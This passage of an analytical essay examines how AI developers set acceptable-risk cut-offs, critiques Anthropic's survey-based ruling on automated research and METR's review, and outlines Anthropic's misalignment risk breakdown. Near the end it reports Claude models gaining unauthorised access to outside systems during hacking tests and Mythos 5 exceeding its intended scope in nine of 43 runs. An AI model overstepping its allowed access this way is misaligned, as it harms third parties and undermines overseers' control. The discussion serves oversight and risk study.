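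People can make the choice just by following a convention. If Alder required the whole 95 percent confidence interval to lie below its pass mark, a model could solve at most 23 of the 50 challenges and still pass. With a 99 percent interval the limit would be 21, and with a 90 percent interval it would be 24. Rudner quotes a statistics textbook's remark that there is "nothing sacred" about the usual levels. If Alder uses 95 percent because everyone else does, it has still decided how often it is willing to pass a dangerous model.

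On this view, calling the risk low in Alder's system card is partly a decision, and the card should explain how much risk would have been too much. Rudner thought scientists were less objective when they made such decisions by intuition. He wanted them to be precise about the value judgments they had made and the ones they might have made instead.

### A rule for when to delay

Decision theory gives a way to calculate how much confidence is enough to act on. *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses* (Jeffrey 1956), a reply to Rudner, set out the standard method. It multiplies the value of each possible outcome by its probability, adds up the results for each action, and selects the action with the highest total.

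Suppose Alder must either release a model now or delay it, and *p* is the probability that releasing it now would cause serious harm. Alder could make two mistakes. It could delay a harmless model, at a cost of C_delay, or release a harmful one, at a cost of C_harm. Delay has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × C_delay, because it is a mistake only if the model is harmless. Release has an expected cost of *p* × C_harm. Delay is therefore the better choice when

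(1 − *p*) × C_delay < *p* × C_harm,

which rearranges to

*p* > C_delay / (C_delay + C_harm).

If a harmful release is 99 times as bad as a needless delay, the cut-off is 1 percent. If it is nine times as bad, the cut-off is 10 percent. Two of Alder's directors could agree that the probability of serious harm is 5 percent, but the one using the first ratio would delay the release and the one using the second would go ahead. Another month of testing would settle their disagreement only if it moved their estimate below 1 percent or above 10 percent.

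All that matters is how many times worse the serious harm is than a needless delay, so nobody has to put a dollar value on a death. Readers can also infer this ratio from a decision. A company that knowingly releases a model with a 5 percent chance of serious harm has treated that harm as at most 19 times as bad as a needless delay. The limit of one in ten million in the illustrative safety case by Buhl and colleagues would imply a ratio of about ten million, and the 10 percent tolerance that METR's drafters gave as an example would imply nine. The comparison is rough, but it shows how far apart two serious proposals can be.

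The rule assumes that a delay prevents all the harm. If competitors are about to release similar models, Alder's delay might prevent only a tenth of it. The cut-off then becomes C_delay / (C_delay + 0.1 × C_harm), which is about 9 percent for the director who thinks harm is 99 times as bad. That director would now release at 5 percent too. This is the arithmetic behind Anthropic's argument that pausing alone may do little good. It also means a company can justify a much riskier release by being pessimistic about its competitors.

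### Reporting a probability instead of a verdict

Jeffrey agreed that the right amount of evidence depends on how bad a mistake would be, but concluded that scientists should therefore report probabilities and let other people decide what to do, instead of accepting or rejecting hypotheses. His example was a batch of polio vaccine that might contain live virus. A doctor wants to give it to children and a vet wants to give it to pet monkeys. The same probability that the batch is safe might be high enough for the monkeys but not for the children, so a scientist who declares it safe or unsafe is likely to mislead one of them. Always using the strictest standard doesn't solve the problem, because the vet would then throw away vaccine that was good enough for the monkeys.

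Following this advice, Alder would change "the risk is low" on its card to "we estimate a 3 percent chance of a serious attack within a year." A water company could use that figure to decide whether to replace its old control software, and an insurer could use it to set a premium.

But the doctor and the vet can make separate decisions, whereas Alder either releases the model or does not. If Alder releases it, the water company cannot opt out of the risk. Someone has to accept or refuse that risk on everyone's behalf, and Jeffrey's division of labour does not determine who.

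Rudner had already answered the general objection in 1953. A scientist who reports a probability of 3 percent has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 3 percent, and has had to decide that the evidence for it was good enough. Jeffrey replied that scientists should not accept hypotheses about probabilities either. He admitted that Rudner's argument was one of the weightiest difficulties for his own view, which needed a satisfactory theory of how evidence determines a probability. He thought the difficulties might be fatal, but not that they would rescue Rudner's view.

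Alder might estimate a 3 percent chance of serious harm if it gives its small volunteer trial little weight, and 8 percent if it takes the trial seriously. Anyone with a cut-off of 5 percent would release on the first figure and delay on the second. A card that printed only "3 percent" would move the judgment call from the verdict to the estimate, where fewer readers would look for it.

### Small choices and hedged claims

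Heather Douglas, in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000), extended the argument to decisions that researchers make long before they reach a conclusion. One of her examples is a study of dioxin, a toxic pollutant, in rats. Pathologists examined the same liver slides in 1978, 1980 and 1990 and counted different numbers of tumours. Counting doubtful cases as tumours risks a false alarm and needless regulation, while leaving them out risks missing a real danger. On this view, as Dressel describes it, science is a sequence of decisions under epistemic risk (the risk of being wrong), but Dressel questions whether the argument refutes value-free science in principle.

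Alder's engineers also face doubtful cases, like those slides. Suppose the model breaks into a practice server but reports the wrong password. Counting this as a success makes a false alarm more likely, while counting it as a failure makes a missed danger more likely. On Douglas's view, the engineer may consider which mistake would be worse. The system card should then identify the doubtful cases and explain which way the team leaned.

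This does not allow the team to decide in whatever way suits the company. In a 2009 book, Douglas distinguished between using values to decide how much evidence to demand and using them as a reason to believe something. Under this distinction, Alder may demand more evidence of safety because an attack on a water company could kill people, but it cannot use next week's launch as a reason to count the break-in as a failure.

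Defenders of value-free science would agree about the launch, but would also object to the first use of values. *Objectivity, value-free science, and inductive risk* (Hoyningen-Huene, 2023) explains that their ideal lets moral and political values influence which topics scientists study, but not how they assess evidence. Alder could choose to study attacks on water companies because it cares about the victims, but would then have to read its logs as though nothing were at stake.

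Gregor Betz defended this ideal in *In Defence of the Value Free Ideal* (2013) by arguing that scientists can hedge a doubtful claim until nobody could reasonably doubt it, instead of accepting or rejecting the original. Alder might report that the chance of serious harm is between 1 and 8 percent, depending mainly on how much weight the volunteer trial deserves. A reader whose cut-off is 10 percent could then release, and one whose cut-off is half a percent would delay. A reader whose cut-off is 5 percent would not know whether to release, but would know to repeat the trial.

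Hedging works less well when the range is very wide, as with OpenAI's statement that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level. Someone also has to decide when a claim is weak enough to be beyond reasonable doubt, which is Rudner's problem again, though less depends on the answer. For a safety report, a range with an explanation of what would change it is still much better than the word "low", because it lets some people estimate the risk and others decide whether to accept it.

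### Who pays for each mistake

Jeffrey also considers a skater who wonders whether the ice on a lake is thick enough. The skater enjoys the afternoon if the ice holds and gets wet if it breaks, so no one else has much reason to make the decision. Alder, by contrast, earns the revenue from a release while strangers bear most of the harm.

Suppose a delay would cost Alder $50 million and its customers another $50 million, while a harmful release would do $9.9 billion of damage. If Alder counts everybody's costs, its cut-off for release is a 1 percent chance of serious harm. But if the company is worth $950 million, that is the most it can lose, so counting only its own costs would raise the cut-off to 50 / (50 + 950), or 5 percent. If Alder used that higher cut-off and honestly estimated a 3 percent chance of serious harm, it would release the model even though a delay would be better for everyone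 taken together.

Moving the decision out of the company removes the company's bias but may introduce the opposite one, because the public blames regulators for disasters more readily than for delaying useful products. An official who counted all of the harm but only a tenth of the benefit lost to delay would have a cut-off of about 0.1 percent. That official would hold back a model with a 0.5 percent chance of harm, even though people as a whole would be better off with it.

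The case for letting outsiders decide therefore has to rest on consent as well as on the hope that they will calculate risk better. The people near a water company never agreed to Alder's release and can't vote out the developer's chief executive, but they can at least vote out a government that accepts too much risk on their behalf.

### Limits that other industries publish

Governments have faced this question before. In the 1980s a public inquiry into a planned British nuclear power station, Sizewell B, recommended that the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the national safety regulator, publish guidelines on how much risk from nuclear power was tolerable. The HSE did so in 1988, and its *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001) applied the approach to industry generally. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission adopted its own safety goals in 1986.

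| Who is at risk | Published level |
|---|---|
| A worker (HSE) | At most a 1 in 1,000 chance of death a year |
| A member of the public who has the risk imposed on them (HSE) | At most 1 in 10,000 a year |
| Either of them (HSE) | Broadly acceptable below about 1 in 1,000,000 a year |
| 50 or more people in a single accident (HSE) | At most 1 in 5,000 a year |
| An average person living near a nuclear plant (NRC) | A risk of prompt death no more than 0.1 percent of the risk from all other accidents |

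Between the upper limits and the broadly acceptable level, a British company must keep reducing the risk until the cost of doing more would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. Deciding what counts as grossly disproportionate is still a judgment call. The NRC's figure works out at roughly one in two million a year. It is a goal for the commission's rules as a whole, not a limit each plant must meet.

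The HSE's limit for the public is ten times stricter than its limit for workers, who are paid and have at least some choice about the job. Alder's neighbours are members of the public in this sense. The HSE's limit for large accidents also includes a probability, which OpenAI's 50-death figure lacks.

CFG, a European think tank, found that government agencies commonly define the acceptable level of risk in nuclear energy, food, medicines and aviation. These levels, such as one in a million, are conventions that no experiment could have discovered. But publishing a limit gives critics who think it is too lax something specific to campaign against.

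### Proposals for AI

AIGI (2025), an AI governance research initiative at the University of Oxford, proposed that developers, regulators and the public use shared risk tiers to discuss how much risk is acceptable. It wants risk managers to consider benefits only after they understand the potential harms. This order should make it harder for enthusiasm about a model to lower the estimate of its danger.

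In *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* (2024), Leonie Koessler, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung recommended that companies state a limit on how likely a given harm may be and use it to help choose capability thresholds. Day-to-day decisions would depend mainly on the capability thresholds, because estimates of risk are still unreliable. The limit would then be the reason Alder's pass mark is 60 percent rather than 40.

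The British Parliament's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee has since concluded, in *Guardrails for growth* (November 18, 2026), that decisions about which risks society should accept "must ultimately rest with Government, accountable to Parliament". The first of the ten gaps it lists in the British framework is the lack of definitions of acceptable harms and risk thresholds. The committee also points out that the AI Security Institute is not a regulator, and that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee any action when a company's assessment of a model differs from the public one.

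The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee took evidence in public. Its *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026) reports that former OpenAI and Anthropic employees explained in October why they had left over safety concerns, and that MPs immediately put this evidence to representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind. Outsiders can rarely watch a company's critics and managers answer the same questions in the company's own review.

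Giving the decision to "Government" still leaves open which part of government decides. Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reproduces a January answer in which a British minister said that four departments shared responsibility for defining thresholds of harm from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The department that housed the AI Security Institute was not among them, so the officials closest to the tests would not decide what result was too dangerous.

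Britain also has little power over how American and Chinese companies train their models, and the committee acknowledges that these companies develop most of the advanced ones. On November 30 the prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on countries to agree that "humans must always retain control over AI systems", as Self reported in *Burnham* (2026). Many countries might support this goal, but it doesn't yet set a limit on risk. Taken literally, "always" permits no chance of losing control, and no developer could show that a powerful model meets that standard.

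Anthropic partly agrees with the argument for outside decisions. In version 3.4 of its policy, it writes that it is probably best for third parties to determine which developers must argue for the safety of their systems and which of those arguments are adequate. If national regulators take on this role, Anthropic wants countries to harmonise their standards of evidence to avoid a race to the bottom. In the meantime, auditors or standards bodies could review the arguments voluntarily. For now, the company makes its own "risk-benefit determination", which explains whether and why the benefits of its models justify the risks.

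However, judging an argument is different from accepting a risk. An auditor could confirm that Alder's evidence supports an estimate of 3 percent without having an opinion on whether 3 percent is tolerable. If Alder chose the cut-off, the auditor would only be checking whether the estimate met the company's own standard. For someone outside the company to decide what risk is acceptable, the auditor would also have to set the cut-off, or at least have the power to reject it.

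### The case for leaving the decision with developers

Developers know their models best because they have the logs and the engineers, and they often learn of a problem months before anyone else. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee itself warns that AI safety will be unmanageable unless the government can assemble people with the right skills. A regulator without such people might set a threshold and then be unable to tell whether a model exceeded it.

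This is a good reason to let developers estimate the probability of harm, but a much weaker reason to let them choose the cut-off. Knowing how a model works gives an engineer no special insight into how many needless delays are worth accepting to prevent one disaster. The two tasks overlap, though. A developer may know better than anyone what would be lost in a delay, such as safety research. And if Douglas is right, the developer's estimate already contains value judgments. Suppose a regulator sets a cut-off of 1 percent, and Alder can reach either 0.8 or 3 percent by defensible methods. Alder would still be making the decision unless someone outside could also question its methods.

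Regulators may also be slow. If an agency took six months to approve each model, every harmless model would arrive six months late, and people would wait longer for benefits such as medical research and security fixes. But setting a limit takes time only once. The HSE has not needed to reconsider its limit of one in 10,000 every time someone opens a factory. Reviewing each model against the limit is the slow part, and a government could leave that to developers and check some of their work.

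Companies may also capture their regulator, so that it serves the industry instead of the public. According to SCL, a society for technology lawyers, a House of Lords committee warned of a "real and growing" risk of this in its report on large language models. A captured regulator could be worse than none if people trusted its approval. But a company has more influence over its own decisions than over a regulator's, so the risk of capture is mainly a reason to make regulators publish their limits and reasons.

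The objection about precision is harder to answer. The HSE can compare its limits with accident records, and nuclear engineers can study how often valves and pumps fail. Nobody has a record of catastrophes caused by AI. *AI safety*, a House of Commons Library briefing (Rough, 2026), describes continuing disagreement about what the risks are and how likely. If competent estimates for one model run from 0.1 to 10 percent, a limit of 1 percent will not settle whether to release it, and quoting the limit to a decimal place would give a false impression of rigour.

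A company that releases a model has accepted some level of risk, even if it refuses to put a number on it, so it still needs a cut-off. One alternative, the minimax rule discussed by Jeffrey, chooses the option with the least bad worst case without estimating how likely each hypothesis is. The rule would forbid releasing any model that could conceivably cause a catastrophe, however unlikely, as long as a catastrophe is worse than a delay. Jeffrey thought the rule too pessimistic as a general policy, but accepted that extreme caution is sometimes wise and that nobody had worked out when. A government that distrusts the estimates could instead set the limit in broad bands, such as "below one in 100", and require developers to show which assumptions would move a model into a different band.

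### What evidence could settle

Much of this dispute is factual. Researchers could give the same evidence about a model to some of its developers, a group of officials and a panel of citizens, then privately ask each person how likely serious harm is and the highest probability of harm at which they would release the model. Suppose the developers answer 2 percent and 5 percent, and the citizens answer 2 percent and 1 percent. They agree on how likely harm is, so more testing is unlikely to resolve their disagreement. If the citizens instead answer 8 percent and 5 percent, they share the developers' cut-off, and the two groups should compare their evidence.

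Researchers could also test whether developers or outsiders estimate risk better by asking both to forecast common events, such as someone getting past a model's filters within 90 days of its release. If developers give each of 100 releases a 5 percent chance of this and it happens to 15 of them, they are underestimating the risk, perhaps because they want to launch. Bad forecasts would weaken the claim that developers should decide because they know most, though good forecasts of small failures would not prove that anyone can forecast catastrophes. Researchers could also run trials of outside approval to measure how much time it takes.

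Three questions here are matters of values: what the ratio between the two costs should be, whether harm to people who never consented should count for more than harm to customers, and whether large benefits for many people can make up for a small chance of killing some of them. A survey can show what people think about these questions, but not that they are right. A parliament has a better claim than a company to answer them for its own citizens. But someone could use Alder's model to attack a water supply in another country, where people would have had no say in the limit, whether Alder set it at 5 percent or Parliament set it at 1 percent.

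## Can a hidden judgment carry a conclusion? Anthropic's rulings on automated AI research

Outsiders can rarely see how a real company makes choices like Alder's. Anthropic's February 2026 ruling on automated research is an exception, because the company showed METR the questionnaire behind it. Anthropic had to decide whether Claude Opus 4.6, its most capable model at the time, could do enough research on its own to dangerously speed up technological progress, especially in AI. It rated the risk "very low". METR agreed with the rating but found the argument for it inadequate.

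### Why Anthropic turned to a survey

Anthropic had hoped to settle the question with benchmarks. It set thresholds in advance on tests of AI research skills, such as training language models and optimising kernels (the low-level programs that run on AI chips). If a model scored below the thresholds, Anthropic could easily rule out that it was able to replace a researcher. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.6 acknowledges that the model had "roughly reached" these thresholds and exceeded most of the ones for short tasks.

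Anthropic did not treat this as crossing the threshold, which it defined as the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at the company. That job requires working reliably over long periods, which short tasks do not test. So Anthropic concluded only that the benchmarks could no longer rule the threshold out. This reading is defensible, but it means that Anthropic could clear the model on a low score alone, while somebody would have to judge whether a high-scoring model had crossed the threshold. OpenAI restricted work on Astra in a similar situation, whereas Anthropic looked for other evidence to rule the threshold out.

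The ruling relied mainly on staff impressions of how the model handled long, complex tasks, and on a survey of 16 employees. Anthropic acknowledged that the ruling "required careful judgment" and that such rulings were getting harder to make with confidence. It also argued that evaluations of long projects may have to depend more on expert opinion, as evaluations of weapons risks already do.

The ruling also mattered less because Anthropic had already promised, with the previous model, to write a sabotage risk report for every frontier model more capable than that one. Each report would meet the standard that applies above the threshold. Anthropic made this promise because it did not want its compliance to depend on "difficult and subjective assessments" like this one.

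The February risk report used the same survey as its main evidence. In the summary, Anthropic described the model as "far from" being able to fully automate research. In the body of the report, it made the weaker claim that the model was "not at (or very close to)" that point.

### Sixteen answers

The most important question was whether Opus 4.6 could become a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools and scaffolding (the software that lets a model act on its own). METR found that the lowest answer available on the questionnaire was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)".

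If all 16 employees had thought the chance was 1 percent, they would all have chosen that answer. They would also have chosen it if they had all thought the chance was 45 percent, or if eight had thought 1 percent and eight 45 percent, for an average of 23 percent. Anthropic would have recorded exactly the same result in all three cases.

The difference matters for a rating of "very low". If, for illustration, a model able to replace a researcher had a one in 1,000 chance of contributing to a catastrophe, the overall risk would be one in 100,000 with a staff estimate of 1 percent and about one in 2,200 with an estimate of 45 percent. METR recommended adding an answer such as "less than 1 percent", or letting people write in any percentage.

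Five of the 16 did not choose the lowest answer at first. Anthropic contacted them and reported in the system card that they had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. One of the five never answered the question directly.

| | Below 50 percent | Another answer | No direct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| First answers | 11 | 5 | 0 |
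| After the follow-up | 15 | 0 | 1 |
| Anthropic's summary | 16 | 0 | 0 |

It was reasonable for Anthropic to ask people what they had meant, since they might have misread the question. But it followed up only with those whose answers implied more risk. Some of the other 11 may have misread the question too, perhaps by imagining a harder threshold than the real one. Alder's engineer also checked for errors in only one direction, by looking for faulty challenges only among the model's failures. METR considered Anthropic's selective follow-up a minor issue and saw no sign of strong pressure on anyone, although it received only summaries of the conversations. Anthropic could have gone back to all 16 people and published their original and follow-up answers.

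The missing answer was a bigger problem. Anthropic told METR that this person "was clearly answering something different", and it reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. Anthropic may have been right that the person misunderstood the question, though this was a judgment call. But reporting a "no" from someone who had not given one was an error. In its original review, METR called the miscounted answer a significant issue.

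The survey's wording may also have influenced the answers. Its title referred to ASL-4, the stricter safety level that Anthropic was trying to rule out, and the table containing the key question asked about abilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months", so employees read what the company expected before they gave their own views. METR thought it was fine to tell people the survey's purpose, but found it plausible that the framing made them somewhat more likely to understate the model's abilities. It rated both this and the small number of respondents as minor issues. Even if the 16 had been a random sample of the research staff and all had said no, as many as 17 percent of the staff could have disagreed (0.83¹⁶ ≈ 0.05).

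METR had a more serious doubt about whether employees can judge such things at all. It was especially sceptical that people could estimate the upper limit of a model's abilities when they had not used it for long. In a trial METR published in 2025, experienced programmers took 19 percent longer with AI tools but believed the tools had made them about 20 percent faster. If Anthropic's employees overrate AI in the same way, Opus 4.6 was even less able to replace a researcher than they thought. The survey's framing could have had the opposite effect on their answers, and nobody knows which effect was larger.

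### From one job to every kind of research

Anthropic's rating covered research in every field, but the survey was only about AI research. The company said it understood this field best and used it as an "early proxy" for the others. METR thought the proxy was probably sound, but wanted an explicit argument that AI would automate AI research before other dangerous fields, such as weapons research. The argument could use trials of how much AI helps researchers in each field, or accounts from experts who have tried to automate their own work.

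In August Anthropic partly did this by looking at other fields, including biotechnology, robotics, energy and semiconductors. According to Mowshowitz, it found that physical bottlenecks still limited AI's effect on the biotechnology development cycle. Its estimate that AI had sped up robotics research by 10 percent came from a single interviewee.

Anthropic also assumed that a model unable to automate research fully posed little risk of this kind. METR objected that progress could speed up enormously before that point. AI might do all the engineering, run every experiment and analyse the results while people still chose what to study. Suppose people spend 5 percent of a project's time choosing its direction and AI does the rest ten times as fast. If the project did not have to wait for computing power, it would go about seven times as fast without AI fully replacing any researcher.

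METR assessed five of the report's main claims and agreed with four. It was uncertain about the claim that the lack of full automation was enough to consider the risk low. That claim links what the employees were asked about to the risk rating, so even a perfect survey would not have settled it.

### What METR agreed with

METR agreed that there was a very low risk of catastrophe from Opus 4.6, or any less capable Anthropic model, automating research in any field, but it found the report's evidence "inadequate to establish this". METR would likely have disagreed with the conclusion if it had had to rely on that evidence alone.

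Anthropic had privately given METR more evidence, including examples of the model's mistakes and an analysis of how staff used it. METR found this helpful but still insufficient. It relied substantially on its own tests of Opus 4.6 and on months of public use without any credible report that the model was automating a dangerous field of research.

Much of this evidence did not exist when Anthropic released the model. Suppose someone in February thought there was a 10 percent chance that Opus 4.6 could automate such a field. Suppose they also thought that, if it could, there was a 90 percent chance that credible reports would appear within a few months. After those months passed without a report, that person should lower the first estimate to about 1 percent. METR's agreement in April therefore does not show that Anthropic had enough evidence in February.

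The choices hidden in the survey weakened Anthropic's argument without making its conclusion false. Anthropic's employees used Opus 4.6 every day and turned out to be right about it, which is some evidence in their favour. But a survey so badly designed that it always produced a "no" would have been right too. To find out whether such surveys work, Anthropic would also need to use them on models that can replace a researcher.

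On their own, METR's grades make the February argument look better than METR thought it was. Its updated review lists four significant issues, three minor ones and no critical ones. METR reserved "critical" for problems likely to affect the report's main conclusion, and the outside evidence supported that conclusion. Without that evidence, METR would probably have asked for much more information, and it would have graded some issues as critical if the answers had not been good enough.

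The original review raised two further issues, one significant and one minor. METR removed them from the updated version because it expected Anthropic to correct the report by disclosing the missing answer and adding the word "modest" to its description of the tooling improvements. Leaving out "modest" had made the result sound stronger, because an employee could have answered no while still expecting a major improvement in tools to turn Opus 4.6 into a replacement researcher. The corrections would make the summary more accurate, but readers still would not know whether people had meant 1 percent or 45 percent.

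### CoBench and the 85 percent mark

By August Anthropic had more capable models and a different threshold, which covered the replacement of all its researchers and a doubling of the pace of AI progress. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog commentary on the company's report, describes the rating for automated research as staying at "low", but with less conviction because models were scoring too high on Anthropic's best task-based tests for the results to be informative. February's report had listed the risk as "very low" in its summary table but "low for the time being" in its body, so a reader could reasonably conclude either that the rating had risen by August or that it had stayed the same.

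Anthropic had also built a new test, CoBench, in which a model has to find the root causes of problems that had come up inside the company and that staff had already solved. Anthropic excluded the problems that Claude Mythos Preview could diagnose reliably. Mowshowitz reports that on the rest, Mythos Preview scored 54.8 percent, Claude Mythos 5 scored 50.3 percent, and an unreleased model called Model 2 scored 62.8 percent. Anthropic thinks a score of 85 percent would represent a model that could fully substitute for its research staff.

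CoBench is closer to real research work than a short coding exercise, and a score is easier to check than an impression. But its results depend on several choices, including the exclusion of easy problems. Strong models would all solve those, so removing them makes CoBench more useful for comparing such models, but it also lowers their scores. Suppose Anthropic started with 200 problems and removed 100, all of which Model 2 could solve. Model 2's 62.8 percent on the rest would then be 81 percent on the full set, and the 85 percent mark would be equivalent to 92.5 percent. Readers can't interpret either number without knowing how many problems Anthropic removed.

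Using only solved problems makes the test easier in another way. Researchers must also decide which problems are worth working on, and some of those turn out to have no solution. A model that excels at diagnosing faults could score 85 percent and still be poor at choosing a research direction.

The number of problems in the test also matters. If there were 100, chance could easily account for Mythos Preview's 4.5-point lead over Mythos 5, and perhaps even for Model 2's eight-point lead over Mythos Preview. An eight-point gap would be hard to explain by chance if there were 1,000.

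Mowshowitz gives no derivation for the 85 percent mark. Anthropic could support it by giving the problems to researchers who had not worked on them. If they typically solved 60 percent, Model 2 would already be better than the staff at this part of the job. If they solved 95 percent, a mark of 85 would be too low to show that a model could replace them. Without a human baseline, 85 percent is an expert's guess about what a replacement researcher would score.

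The guess may not have affected the ruling. Model 2 fell 22 points short, so it would have passed only if Anthropic had set the mark below 63 percent. Even then, Anthropic could have argued from other evidence that the model could not replace its researchers. The mark will matter more when a model scores close to it, at 83 percent for example.

### When staff opinion moved the other way

The August report also includes employees' opinions, which had become less reassuring. Mowshowitz writes that "substantial numbers of engineers" were starting to say that models could replace junior employees within several months. In February, Anthropic had ruled that Opus 4.6 did not reach the threshold, largely on the grounds that nobody believed something very similar about it.

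The same opinion counted for less in August because the threshold now concerned the entire research staff. The change is reasonable, since replacing a company's most junior researchers may not speed up progress much if senior researchers still have to make the difficult decisions. The new threshold's second part, on the pace of progress, also addresses METR's objection that research could accelerate before AI fully automated it. But the change makes the two rulings harder to compare, because staff might have given a different answer if asked February's question again in August.

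METR had asked for more respondents, neutral wording and more precise probabilities. Mowshowitz's account doesn't give the number of engineers or a probability, so readers cannot compare it directly with the 16 answers from February. An improved survey would show how many employees thought replacement was likely, how likely they thought it was, and how long they had used the model.

The outside evidence that supported February's conclusion will also be harder to get. The public had used Opus 4.6 for months, but according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), Anthropic does not plan to release Model 2. A lack of public reports about Model 2 is therefore not evidence that it cannot automate research. Assessors must rely much more on the company's internal tests and opinions, where hidden judgments can do the most damage.

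### Had progress doubled?

The second part of the August ruling was about speed. Anthropic believed that AI was accelerating its research but had not yet doubled the pace of progress. METR thought the mid-July models had plausibly crossed that threshold already.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated the pace of progress using unusually broad access to the company's data. According to the summary in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), its central estimate was that abilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with an uncertainty range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations, so even a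 reader who saw all of it would have had to make judgment calls.

One such call is which models to count. Mowshowitz notes that including recent internal models raised the estimate of acceleration from about 1.7 times to about 1.9, as measured on Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. Someone looking only at public models could argue that progress had jumped once, with Mythos, and had otherwise continued at its old pace.

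The result also depends on which earlier period is used for comparison. Suppose the index used to rise by an average of 10 points a year and now rises by 19, which is 1.9 times as fast. Anthropic's threshold requires a comparison with the fastest sustained rate before AI gave significant help. If that rate was 11 points a year, progress is only 1.7 times as fast. If AI was already helping during the earlier period and the rate without it would have been 9 points, progress is 2.1 times as fast.

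Ajeya Cotra concluded in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the redacted evidence. Anthropic wrote in its share offering filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Because the uncertainty range includes both 1.5 and 2.5, the two positions may differ mainly over who bears the burden of proof. Anthropic can reasonably say "not yet" if someone else must show that progress has doubled, but the evidence is too weak if Anthropic must show that it hasn't.

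Outside testers do not necessarily make this ruling for the company. When METR (2026) evaluated Claude Opus 5.5 in September, it asked whether AI had dramatically accelerated Anthropic's research, but did not aim to check whether the company had complied with any particular threshold.

### Evidence that a choice had changed a decision

Showing that one of these choices mattered in practice requires evidence that it changed the ruling and that the ruling changed what Anthropic did. For the February ruling, the best evidence would be the internal drafts of Anthropic's report on the model's capabilities. If a draft written after the first survey answers concluded that Anthropic could not rule out the threshold, and the final version concluded that it could, the follow-up conversations probably changed the ruling.

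It would be harder to show that this affected the release. Anthropic had already promised to write the sabotage report that the threshold would have required, so a different ruling might have changed little. It would help to have a note from the time recording what the company would have done if it had not ruled the threshold out. The survey mattered a great deal if Anthropic would have delayed the model or tightened its security. If it would have released the model in the same week with the same safeguards, the survey's flaws affected the published argument more than the decision.

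Anthropic could measure the effect of the wording by randomly giving half of a group of employees the original questionnaire and the other half a neutral one with finer probabilities. If 10 percent of people thought replacement was likely under the original wording and 30 percent under the neutral one, the experiment would need about 62 people in each half to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. Anthropic has enough staff for this, but before a new model is released, it may not have 124 people who know the model well.

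For CoBench, the important evidence would be when Anthropic chose the 85 percent mark and when it first saw the models' scores. If it chose the mark first, it cannot have done so to keep Model 2 below it. Any early draft with a lower mark would be worth investigating, especially if the mark was below 63 percent.

A ruling that progress had doubled would have had clearer consequences. Mowshowitz lists the safeguards Anthropic planned to complete by the time its models reached the threshold, including ambitious new security research and comprehensive logs of all critical AI development. He thinks the company was not close to finishing all of them. If Anthropic had ruled in August that it had crossed the threshold, it would have been behind on its plans. Evidence that it would then have moved staff or computing power to those safeguards, or slowed its research until they were ready, would show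 that the judgment about a doubling affected more than the wording of a report.

In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic has since proposed publishing how much of its AI research is done by AI and how it divides its computing power. Publishing these figures regularly would let outsiders compare the company's rulings with changes in how it works, although someone would still have to decide what counts as research done by AI.

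## Can a risk rating of "low" be checked?

Anthropic's August 2026 report rates the risk from misaligned models "low", up from "very low" in February. The rating rests mainly on a chain of written claims. Readers can follow most of it, but the claims state likelihood in words such as "unlikely", and the conclusion depends heavily on the numbers people attach to those words.

### How Anthropic breaks the risk down

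The August rating covers Claude Mythos 5 and the unreleased Model 2. Anthropic counts a computation inside a model as misaligned if it could influence the model's output and a reasonable person who fully understood it would object to it, for example because it is unethical or illegal. According to Mowshowitz, who went through the argument claim by claim, honest mistakes don't count as misaligned.

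Anthropic distinguishes three kinds of misalignment. Known misalignment is misalignment that Anthropic has reason to think exists. Unknown pervasive misalignment would affect a model's behaviour across a broad range of tasks. Unknown context-dependent misalignment would appear only in conditions narrow enough for training and testing to miss, such as when a model controls a payment system. For each kind, Anthropic multiplies the probability that it occurs (P), the expected harm if it does (H) and the share of that harm that nobody prevents (U). The total risk is the sum of the three P × H × U products.

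| Kind of misalignment | Probability | Harm if it occurs | Share not prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known | High | Low (Claim 2) | Low (Claim 5) |
| Unknown, pervasive | Very low (Claim 3) | Not rated separately | Somewhat low (Claim 6) |
| Unknown, context-dependent | Rated jointly with harm | Low, with probability included (Claim 4) | Low (Claim 5) |

Mowshowitz points out that this formula is true by definition. It is useful only if someone can estimate the factors.

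### Data, experience and belief

Anthropic has the most data on known misalignment, because it can search for cases. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to outside organisations' systems during hacking tests. Claude's instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected Claude to the real internet. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case of similar or worse severity. It published these results in September, after setting the August rating. One of the four cases was from January and involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, the main subject of February's report. Anthropic did not find it until August, so February's rating relied on an incomplete record.

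The August record was also incomplete. When Anthropic called the expected harm from known misalignment low, it had not reviewed the transcripts of a UK AISI test in which Mythos 5 exceeded the intended scope in nine of 43 runs (21 percent) and affected real people and organisations. That rate is not an estimate for ordinary use, because AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and Anthropic's cyber safeguards were off. Anthropic published its assessment of the test, *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), ten weeks after the risk report.

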